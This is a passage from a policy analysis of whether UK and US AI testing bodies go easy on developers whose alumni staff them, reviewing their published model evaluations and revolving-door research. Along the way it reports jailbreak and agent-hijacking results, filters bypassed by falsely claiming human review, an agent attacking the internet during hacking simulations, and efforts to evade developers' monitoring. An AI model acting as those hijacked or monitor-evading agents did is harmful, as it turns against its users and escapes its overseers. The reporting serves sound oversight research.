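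The institute came closer to criticising a product decision in the same document. By default, OpenAI shows outsiders summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing during long hacking simulations. The institute warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. This is a specific complaint about something OpenAI controls, but it appears in a long technical list where few people will have noticed it.

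The Trends Report criticises developers more broadly. The institute wrote that differences in how well safeguards work usually depend on how much effort a company has put into them and which systems it has chosen to protect best. This means that some developers could do better and have chosen not to. The institute did not name them, so no particular company had to answer the criticism.

Two later entries come closer to judging companies. In July 2026 the institute described its attempts to get past frontier developers' internal monitoring systems, again without naming a developer in the summary. In October it published its view of the practices that developers most urgently need. Checking named companies against that list would be new for the institute.

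This restraint is partly by design, since ministers gave the institute no role in release decisions. Its staff may also be harsher in private. The institute has also followed ministers on policy at times. In the 2024 progress report, Hogarth listed among the core tenets of the government's strategy that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". An official body would normally say something like that about its government's policy, whoever chaired it, so the statement is poor evidence that Hogarth's background influenced him.

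### What developers changed

Some companies have clearly strengthened their safeguards since the institute began testing. The best public sign of this is the rise from ten minutes to seven hours in the expert effort needed to get past them. The Trends Report credits the improvement to extra training, real-time filters and faster repair of new jailbreaks. The institute describes finding weaknesses and helping developers fix them as a key part of its work. OpenAI and Anthropic support this in their own documents, where they credit it with finding vulnerabilities.

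It is hard to say how much of that rise the institute caused. The two models compared are anonymous and may come from different companies. Developers also run their own attacks and pay other testers. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and says it checks new models against jailbreaks found earlier. This is how an outside tester's finding would lead to a lasting fix, but OpenAI doesn't credit the institute with any particular fix in that passage.

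After the July incident, OpenAI made a more visible promise to review how it handles outside testing, including how it identifies risky tests, responds to requests for internet access, and agrees on monitoring and on when to stop. These reforms are sensible, but they concern the conditions under which others test its models. The stricter monitoring that OpenAI introduced with Astra was mainly a response to the earlier break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve the institute.

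The institute's own reforms are the best documented. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of leaving it on by default. The institute also promised live monitoring that can block an agent, checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and a search of past tests for similar behaviour that was missed. It promised an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes and the remaining work.

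The Astra tests also showed that a clear instruction to stay off the internet cut the attacks from 12% of simulations to 0.4%. Any customer can easily add such an instruction, but an agent that runs thousands of tasks would still break it occasionally. A developer could build such limits into its products, but nothing published so far shows that OpenAI did so because of this finding.

### Partners and money

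The institute also works with the companies it tests. In September 2025 it described its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, and in October it published the data poisoning research with Anthropic. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. In May it announced one with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

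The DeepMind agreement came a week before a Trends Report in which the institute declined to compare developers, but the timing is probably a coincidence, since the institute had kept its May 2024 results anonymous long before the agreement. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI did not stop it from publishing faults in both companies' models less than a year later, so any protection a developer gets from partnership seems rather weak.

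DeepMind and Microsoft better fit the worry that the institute is lenient toward its partners, because each has a partnership and the institute has published no adverse finding that names either. But it has published none that names Meta or xAI either, and its blog has no announcement of a partnership with them. With so few cases, a single adverse report on a DeepMind model could change the conclusion.

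Companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the institute runs for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 it announced 60 funded projects and £27 million in total from all partners. The money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for tests of the donors' models. The more realistic danger, which a count of blog entries would not detect, is that companies influence which questions get funded or that officials come to think of donors as colleagues.

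Unpublished results are a bigger gap in the evidence. The institute had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, but most of its findings about individual models have never been published with the models named. Those findings could include blunt warnings that companies acted on, or serious faults that everyone agreed to keep quiet, so the institute's critics and defenders can each assume what suits them.

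The institute's lack of information about how companies train their leading models matters most when it disagrees with a company. In the dispute over why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, Anthropic can look at what it changed in training. The institute can run more simulations and study what the models write, but it has to rely on Anthropic's account of how they were trained.

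## What the US center said in public, and about whom

The US center has published much less than the UK institute. Since it was renamed in June 2025, all the specific faults it has reported in named developers' models have been in Chinese models. It also found serious faults in American products, but left the companies to describe them.

### Nine tests of named models

NIST's list of the center's news has 21 entries and leaves out at least two evaluations. Most entries are about testing methods, guidance or partnerships. Nine known publications report work on a named developer's models.

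The count of faults for the UK institute was based on titles and one-line summaries. NIST cuts its summaries off mid-sentence, so the table uses each publication's main findings instead. This rule is slightly looser, and applying it to the UK institute would add two faults to its count, from joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

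| Published | Models | Main findings | Fault reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, with the UK institute | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Capabilities; public jailbreaks usually got past the safeguards | Yes |
| December 2024, with the UK institute | OpenAI's o1 | Capabilities | No |
| 25 September 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic systems | Unspecified "security issues", since fixed | No |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind US models; easy to hijack and jailbreak | Yes |
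| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release; heavily censored in Chinese | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier; cheap | No |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Probably the best open-weight model; mixed safeguards | Yes |
| 23 July 2026, with the UK institute | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Well behind the best US models at hacking; weak safeguards | Yes |
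| 17 September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Strongest open-weight model at hacking | Unclear |

A technical blog post from January 2025 could count as another report of a fault in an American model. The center's researchers tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. Known attacks worked 11% of the time and new ones 81%. The post is not in the table because its summary names no developer. Both findings about Claude came out before Trump took office.

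Censorship does not count as a fault here because it is neither a failed safeguard nor an unrequested harmful act. The center clearly considers it a fault, and counting it would add Kimi K2 Thinking to the list.

### Agreements with developers

The center signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early access in 2026, in the deals that Sriram Krishnan helped broker. The center has published no test of a named model from any of these three companies.

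The center's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, might turn out to matter more. Under it, the center helps evaluate AI when agencies buy it. A developer can ignore a tester with no legal powers, but it may take the results seriously if a bad one could lose it federal customers.

### Five days in September 2025

In September 2025 the center announced security findings about American and Chinese models within the same week. On the 25th, CAISI (2025) wrote that it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to "identify security issues with their advanced AI systems". It did not describe the issues, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements the companies had made.

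OpenAI's post was much more specific. The center had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could in some circumstances take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

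Anthropic described work by American and British testers on the filters that block dangerous requests to Claude. The testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw. These are good results, and they support the capacity view because they show that the center had people who could find flaws the companies' own staff had missed.

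On the 30th CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

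Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The center had shown in both cases that an attacker could turn an agent against its user, but OpenAI received a note of thanks while DeepSeek drew a warning from a cabinet secretary.

Some of this difference is arguably justified. Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw privately and wait for a fix. OpenAI could repair its service for every customer in a day, whereas nobody can recall a DeepSeek model that people have already downloaded, so its users needed a public warning more. DeepSeek's jailbreak results were also far worse. But these reasons don't explain why the center stayed so vague about ChatGPT Agent. By 25 September OpenAI had closed the hole and described it in public, so the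 center could have described it too without helping an attacker.

### From "dominates" to "probably"

The later evaluations of Chinese models are more sober. In December 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the center's test when it was run in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. The center stressed how few people had downloaded the model. Its table shows that Kimi beat both GPT-5 and Opus 4 on one of the two mathematics tests, but the text does not mention this.

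DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026. DeepSeek's own tests put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. To combine the tests, the center used a method from educational measurement that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so solving a hard task counts for more. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

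The center said it had committed to its set of tests beforehand, which addresses the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model had been cheaper.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most balanced of the series. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that had no openly criminal purpose but involved developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. The center judged the model's safeguards and security "mixed".

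The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. On the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 exploit tasks, it never ran code of its choice on a target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could be dangerous to a small, badly defended company.

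### Were the Chinese models simply worse?

Other testers broadly agree with the center about capabilities. The center rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI found the same on short cyber tasks, but on long simulated attacks it found that GLM-5.2 only matched a model seven months older. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the center were exaggerating America's lead, its estimate for GLM-5.2 should have been larger than UK AISI's, but it was slightly smaller.

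The evidence on safeguards is weaker because the center tested American and Chinese models under different conditions. For the GLM-5.2 report, it tested the American models with all the filters that ordinary customers get, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. The comparison is useful to someone who plans to run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, but it shows little about the safety of Z.ai's online service. The center acknowledged that tests of the Chinese companies' services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

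The criticism has some outside support. The UK institute endorsed the finding about Kimi K3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its figures deserve some caution.

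Real differences between the models therefore explain much of what the center found when it compared them, but not why it described only the Chinese models' faults. American models had faults too, and the center had found some of them itself.

### The mission

The second explanation is that the center was following orders. In May 2025, shortly before the renaming, Lutnick described a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Two months later, Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

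The center's mandate is also lopsided. NIST lists the center's tasks, which include assessing the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but looking for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. The center may test American models for dangers to national security, and does, but nobody has told it to publish their weaknesses.

The timing fits this explanation. Under Biden, the center published two findings about the weaknesses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After it was renamed, it published no comparable details about an American model. With so few findings, this change is only weak evidence.

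The center's mission seems to have influenced what it tested and wrote about more than what it found. A test for Communist Party talking points, for example, was always likely to embarrass Chinese developers more than American ones. But an office that only wanted to promote American products would hardly have reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper or that GLM-5.2 resisted every known hijacking attack.

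It is also unclear whether the center's own staff decide what to publish. Senator Budd asked in June 2026 about the reported order to stop publishing, yet three evaluations of Chinese models appeared over the next three months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men.

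The center even follows the president in its vocabulary. Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the center's latest draft guidance is about "SI-driven uplift", meaning the extra help that an AI system gives an attacker. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to obey the same order.

### Fear of losing access

The third explanation is that the center kept quiet about faults in American models to protect its access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic can punish a critical tester by refusing it access to their next model, but the developer of an open-weight Chinese model can't, because anyone can download the model.

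The center needs American companies' help even for its work on China. To measure how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind American models, it ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of the public versions' safeguards switched off, since a model that refuses a hacking task gets no score for it. Without this special access, the center would have had trouble showing how large the American lead was.

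Still, fear of losing access can't be the full explanation. The UK institute depends on the same companies, yet in 2026 it published serious faults in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The US center could also test OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama models without asking anyone, because they are as easy to download as DeepSeek's. It used gpt-oss for comparison but has not published a separate evaluation of either. Llama may have been too far behind the frontier to be worth the effort, and a harsh report on gpt-oss could have annoyed OpenAI. Even so, the lack of separate evaluations is more consistent with the center's mission than with dependence on access.

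The center's mission probably best explains its choice of subjects, and fear of losing access may have made it more cautious. Neither depends on how many of its staff came from industry.

### The government against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government treated Anthropic, an American developer, far more harshly than the center had treated DeepSeek. In February the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage military systems. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

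The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and Anthropic wanted tighter limits. The center kept using the company's models. In April, two months after another part of the government designated Anthropic a security risk, the center compared DeepSeek V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to show how far ahead America was.

Collin Burns was also removed from the center that month, and the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. The controls at least had a stated safety reason, a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable's safeguards.

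Relations improved after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July (CAISI, 2026) and included results for Mythos Preview with some safeguards off. Those results would have been hard to get without Anthropic's help, so the working relationship seems to have survived the dispute. In September Fasano and colleagues cited the center's assessment of GLM-5.3 alongside their own warning about the model. The company and the center were now making much the same case about the dangers of Chinese open-weight models.

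The government's severity towards Anthropic was not rigorous oversight. A rigorous overseer responds to faults, so two companies with the same fault get similar treatment, and a company can find out what it must fix. The February designation had nothing to do with a fault in a model. Anthropic could have avoided it by loosening its restrictions, which is an odd incentive for a safety regime to create.

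The June controls are a harder case because the flaw was real and Anthropic fixed it. But the department left other models on the market that, according to Anthropic, could do the same, and it never published a standard that would explain the difference in treatment.

Suppose a traffic officer stops only the mayor's political rival. The rival may really have been speeding, and may drive more slowly afterwards, but we learn very little from the ticket about how the officer treats speeding in general. Other drivers will mostly learn not to annoy the mayor. Similarly, a developer that watched what happened to Anthropic that year would have good reason to stay friendly with the administration, however good or bad its own safeguards were.

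## What systematic studies show, in AI and in older regulated industries

Researchers need many cases to show how officials with a particular background usually behave, and the US government's treatment of Anthropic in one year is only one case. In AI, researchers have mostly counted the ways companies try to influence policy. In broadcasting, finance and patents, they have compared officials' careers with their decisions, but the results conflict. Most of those studies also concern officials who later left for industry, while the main worry about the AI testing bodies is people who came from industry.

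### Interviews from early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. At that time the UK institute was about three months old, Irving and Christiano had not yet started their government jobs, and nobody in the US, the UK or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The experts were therefore mostly describing what they had seen in Congress and what they expected to see elsewhere.

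The experts came from Congress, universities, research organisations and civil society. Most worked in the US, but three worked at EU think tanks and one at a British think tank. The team did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of channels through which companies might influence policy and said which ones mattered most in AI.

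Interviewees named agenda-setting, or steering the discussion towards some problems and away from others, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13. Next came influence over academics (10), control of information (9), the technical or social standing of industry figures (7) and influence over the media (7). Wei and colleagues also asked about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry, but it was not among the six named most often.

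The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Some did not see it as a major problem yet, and others expected it to become one once governments had rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts were independent of the industry and uninterested in working in it later. The experts' examples were mainly people who had left government. Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped found the developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to Microsoft.

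They said much less about people moving from industry into government. A former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices made "the most extreme" forms of regulation somewhat less likely. That could be a sign of capture, but it could also mean that experts sometimes talk politicians out of unworkable rules.

No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, although earlier research says financial regulators identified with theirs. The view that hiring lab alumni leads to regulatory capture depends largely on such shared loyalties and assumptions. However, there were hardly any AI regulators in early 2024, so few could have identified with the industry.

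Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public interest. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would have had trouble agreeing on which outcomes cause such harm.

The numbers measure how many interviews named a channel, not how much influence companies have through it. An official's reluctance to embarrass former colleagues might rank low even if it mattered a lot, because it is hard to see from outside, unlike lobbying, which leaves public records and gets heavy press coverage. The team also chose its experts partly for convenience, and it warned against using the results to predict what would happen once regulators were at work.

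### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted reported cases instead of asking for opinions. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawn from earlier research and investigations by groups such as Corporate Europe Observatory. Two team members then independently read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found.

The final count was 249 instances. Ten, or 4%, were revolving-door cases, in which an official took a conflicting role in industry or someone from industry took one in government. Six were in the US, three in the UK and one in France. In four of the ten, two in the US and two in the UK, the official still had a stake in a company while in office. The articles much more often described companies ignoring or stretching existing laws, or trying to influence public debate.

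The news search returned almost twice as many results for the US as for the UK, so it would have found more American cases even if both countries had behaved identically. Three quarters of the articles were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The difference in cases therefore doesn't show that the US has twice as big a problem as Britain.

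The other 25 articles came from a collection that researchers had built by sharing news about capture with one another. Revolving-door cases appeared in 24% of those articles, compared with 5% of the Reuters stories, and lobbying appeared in 40%, compared with 3%. Six of the ten revolving-door cases therefore come from a quarter of the sample, and the totals for both depend heavily on how the team found its articles.

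The annotators also found the mechanisms hard to recognise. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. In another 44 they agreed on at least one, and in the remaining 35 they agreed on none. They went through every disagreement together and dropped the labels they could not agree on. For example, one annotator had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

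This is a reasonable way to develop a new classification, but another group of readers could have reached a quite different total. The team also makes its position clear by describing capture as something policymakers should treat as an emergency. That may be right, but a count of news stories is weak evidence for it.

A revolving-door label means only that someone moved. It would probably apply to Collin Burns, who spent only four days in office, and to a former lab scientist who spent years publishing faults in her old employer's models. Birhane and colleagues write that their results don't address correlations with regulatory outcomes or effects on them. The ten cases therefore show that such moves happen and make the news, but not whether the people who moved were lenient.

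### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies might also influence regulators by supplying most of the information regulators rely on. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments to US federal agencies. They gathered comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies, removed short comments and form letters, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

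A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many at the same length, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Only individuals cited less than businesses did. These results suggest that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical material, since we would then expect their comments to contain the most references.

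Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so some firms may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Organisations of every kind commonly cited their own work, but 38 commenters made more than half of these citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies control regulators through information. That seems right, but counting references misses information that developers provide without citing anything, such as descriptions of unpublished tests of their own models. The agency may not be able to get this information from anyone else.

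The team also couldn't test whether the comments influenced regulation, because many of the 40 requests have not led to one. Researchers who study older fields of regulation can compare a draft rule with the final one. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies cited a public comment, they made no change to the binding text about two thirds of the time. Agencies may therefore acknowledge comments mainly to protect themselves in court, and counting only the acknowledgements would greatly overestimate the commenters' influence.

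The study has no data on the careers of the officials who read the comments, but it suggests that if AI companies get their way with US agencies, they probably don't do it by presenting more written evidence than everyone else. That makes lobbying, private meetings and personal ties more likely explanations, and a former colleague in the agency could help with all three.

### Officials who came from industry

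The best-known tests of whether industry background affects regulators' decisions come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications in the US. The FCC suits this research because several commissioners vote on the same cases, so a difference between the votes of a former broadcaster and a career official can't be due to the case.

Two studies of the FCC disagree on whether regulators' industry backgrounds affect their decisions, the question that matters most for the AI bodies. Gormley (1979) found that when people moved from the broadcasting industry to the FCC, decisions in the industry's favour became more likely. Cohen (1986) also considered the jobs that commissioners took afterwards, and found that their industry background was unimportant in explaining how they voted. Both summaries come from *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive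 Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2024).

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the cause. A president who wants light regulation may appoint a broadcaster as commissioner who already favors it. The broadcaster's votes would then be lenient, but the same president might otherwise have appointed an equally lenient lawyer. At the AI bodies, selection could have the opposite effect if the most worried lab staff are the ones who leave for government. In either case, a simple comparison of decisions would not separate the effect of an official's career from the reason for the appointment.

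Votes also show only how an official decided, not how the question got onto the agenda. Industry influence can also work through how officials frame an issue and which subjects they never raise, according to NewsLab's summary of a study of policy debate at the FCC. In AI, this suggests looking at which risks a testing body examines, because its senior technical staff help decide that.

The most direct evidence of favourable treatment comes from farming. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, studied how quickly the US Department of Agriculture approved genetically modified seeds between 1995 and 2010. She compared companies with and without a tie to an official there, meaning one who had worked for the company or later joined it, and controlled for differences between the companies, the crops and the regulatory conditions of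 the time.

Connected companies got more favourable outcomes, but only until the official left the department for a company. If companies had benefited mainly from the official's knowledge of the rules, they should have done best after hiring that person, so Katic attributes the advantage to influence. Companies with a poor regulatory record were also more likely to have such ties, which makes it less likely that connected companies did well just because they were good at applying.

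However, faster approval is not always more lenient. An official who used to work at a seed company may understand its application sooner and have fewer questions, without being less rigorous. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know whether the quickly approved seeds caused more problems later.

Katic also examined why agencies hire from industry. Using the careers of commissioners at 17 independent US agencies from 1887 to 2000, she found evidence that agencies do so both to learn how to regulate better and to gain the industry's cooperation. The UK institute has reason to want both, since it depends on developers for information and access. Katic thinks the gains in knowledge and cooperation may partly make up for the favourable treatment, but her results don't show which is larger.

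### Officials who leave for industry

Research on financial regulators and patent examiners mainly tests whether officials adjust their behaviour because they hope for a job in industry. That could happen in the AI bodies too, but the research doesn't show whether someone who came from Google DeepMind is lenient towards it.

If hopes of industry jobs made officials lenient, lenient officials should move to industry more often. In finance, several studies found the reverse. Emery and Faccio report that Agarwal and colleagues (2014), Lucca and colleagues (2014) and deHaan and colleagues (2015) all associated leniency with fewer moves into industry, while aggressive regulators seemed to do better. Cohen had found a similar pattern among FCC commissioners.

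The usual explanation is that employers can't observe a regulator's skill directly. A bank examiner who finds a problem that the bank's own accountants missed has shown her skill, and the bank may want to hire her. A tester at the UK institute who breaks a developer's newest safeguard is in much the same position.

A study of patent examiners found the opposite. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners who granted more patents to a company were more likely to get a job there later. Nearly 30% of US patent applications come from companies that have hired at least one former examiner. The link between grants and later jobs is what we would expect if examiners were trying to please a future employer, though an examiner who knows a company's technology well may both approve more of its applications and be more useful to it.

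Tenekedjieva (2020) found a similar pattern among state insurance commissioners. Those who went on to industry jobs had been lenient in their financial oversight. Between 2000 and 2018, 38% of commissioners joined the industry after their terms. She also found that oversight was stricter where laws limited these moves, which suggests that governments can change how officials behave in office by restricting the jobs they take afterward.

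Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) studied rulemaking rather than enforcement. Agency employees who later left for the private sector issued fewer regulations than colleagues who stayed, and the rules they did issue cost companies less to follow.

A study of private credit-rating analysts may help explain why these results conflict. Kempf (2020) followed the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investment banks generally preferred to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. So being strict in general but lenient towards one company can help an analyst's career. A study that measures only an official's average strictness would miss this, as would a count of all the faults that an AI testing body publishes.

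Emery and Faccio tested what happens after officials leave government. They checked whether 420,153 people who held senior jobs at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018 had previously worked at any of 187 federal agencies. More than half of the companies had at least one former official in a senior job. When a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, the company's chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire.

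The government seems to have paid more as a result. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after such an appointment, and the price increases were 24% larger. This happened mainly with simpler contracts, so the complexity of the work doesn't explain it.

Emery and Faccio found limited evidence that officials did companies favours before joining them, so they think companies hire former officials mainly for their current knowledge. Companies were 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before an official joined them, but they may have hired the official to help carry out that contract.

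The study found no increase in contracts when a former official joined more than two years after leaving government. The median gap in that group was 14 years, so the study mostly compares recent leavers with people who left long ago. It can't show whether a two-year waiting period, of the kind that critics of Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic might want, is long enough.

### What AI oversight has to count

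Emery and Faccio write that research on the revolving door is inconclusive, even though it covers fields with decades of records. In those fields, researchers could compare many similar decisions and identify officials with different careers. The table lists the closest equivalents in AI.

| Study | Career move tested | What researchers could compare | Closest equivalent in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
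| Gormley; Cohen | From industry; Cohen also tested moves to it | FCC commissioners' votes | None, as no AI body publishes individual officials' votes on a model |
| Katic | Both directions | Speed of seed approvals | The time testers spend on a model, which is rarely public |
| Agarwal, Lucca, deHaan and their colleagues | To industry | Strictness of financial regulators | The AI Office's enforcement, which began in August 2026 |
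| Tabakovic and Wollmann | To industry | Patents granted to each company | None, as the testing bodies don't approve or reject models |
| Tenekedjieva | To industry | Oversight by different states' commissioners | The new AI laws of California, New York and Illinois |
| Kempf | To industry | Analysts' ratings | Separate British and American tests of the same model |

Kempf's design is perhaps the easiest to imagine using in AI. The UK institute and the US center have both tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and reached similar conclusions about its hacking skills. If they did this for a hundred models from many companies, a researcher could check whether one body was consistently more lenient toward the companies its staff came from. So far only a handful of these paired tests exist, and the best-documented ones involve Chinese developers, and none of the leading officials is known to have worked for them.

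There are also far too few cases for the other designs. If officials from industry chose the more lenient option 60% of the time and everyone else did so 50% of the time, a researcher would need nearly 400 decisions from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. By late October 2026, the British and American bodies had together published about 16 tests of named models, counting each joint report once.

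Even those 16 are group decisions. A team runs the tests, managers approve the text, and in the US the White House may have a say in what is published. Some recent British reports name their authors, but those authors may not have helped decide whether to publish. A patent approval can reasonably be treated as the examiner's own choice, but nobody outside the US center can tell who decided to describe the flaws in ChatGPT Agent only as "security issues".

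The AI Office may produce better data, because it has legal powers and deals with many companies at once. If it opens cases and imposes fines, researchers could compare how it treats companies with similar faults. But the Commission speaks as an institution, and researchers studying staffing would need to know which officials handled each case.

Careers are easier to trace. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists former members of the Biden administration with ties to the AI industry. A study like Tabakovic and Wollmann's could use such a list, but it would also need a record of what each official decided about each company while in government. No such record is public for the people who test AI models.

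## Whether strictness follows industry background

People outside the testing bodies cannot see what each official decided, so they can only make cruder comparisons, either between the three bodies or within one body before and after a change of leader.

### Three bodies in order

A rank of 1 means the most industry background or the greatest strictness. The numbers in brackets are counts of published adverse findings up to late October 2026. They are based on the looser counting rule for both testing bodies, include joint reports in both bodies' totals, and exclude the US center's unclear result on GLM-5.3.

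| | UK institute | US center | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry background of senior technical staff | 1 | 2 | 3, probably |
| Stringency of written rules | tied last | tied last | 1 |
| Named adverse findings, all developers | 1 (5) | 2 (4) | 3 (0) |
| Named adverse findings, American developers | 1 (4) | 2 (1) | 3 (0) |
| Known fixes by developers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of these ranks are uncertain. The AI Office ranks last on industry background mainly because academics led the drafting of the Code, and counting the past jobs of the officials who enforce the Act could change that rank. The row on fixes relies on what developers credit to each tester in their own documents, and the AI Office has only just begun to use its powers.

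Whether industry background goes with strictness or leniency depends on which row is used. The rankings on findings and fixes exactly match the ranking by industry background, so the body with the most lab alumni looks toughest. But the AI Office, which has the fewest, ranks first on written rules.

Even the matching rows are weak evidence, because three bodies can be ranked in only six orders. If staffing had nothing to do with strictness, the two rankings would still match exactly one time in six, or about 17%. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. An exact reversal is as likely as an exact match, and someone would have treated that as a discovery too, so chance alone would produce one or the other one time in three.

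Trying several measures makes a chance match more likely. With three unrelated measures of strictness, the chance that at least one matches the staffing order exactly is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. The matching rows here are related, since a tester that finds more faults will usually prompt more fixes, so they count as roughly one match rather than three.

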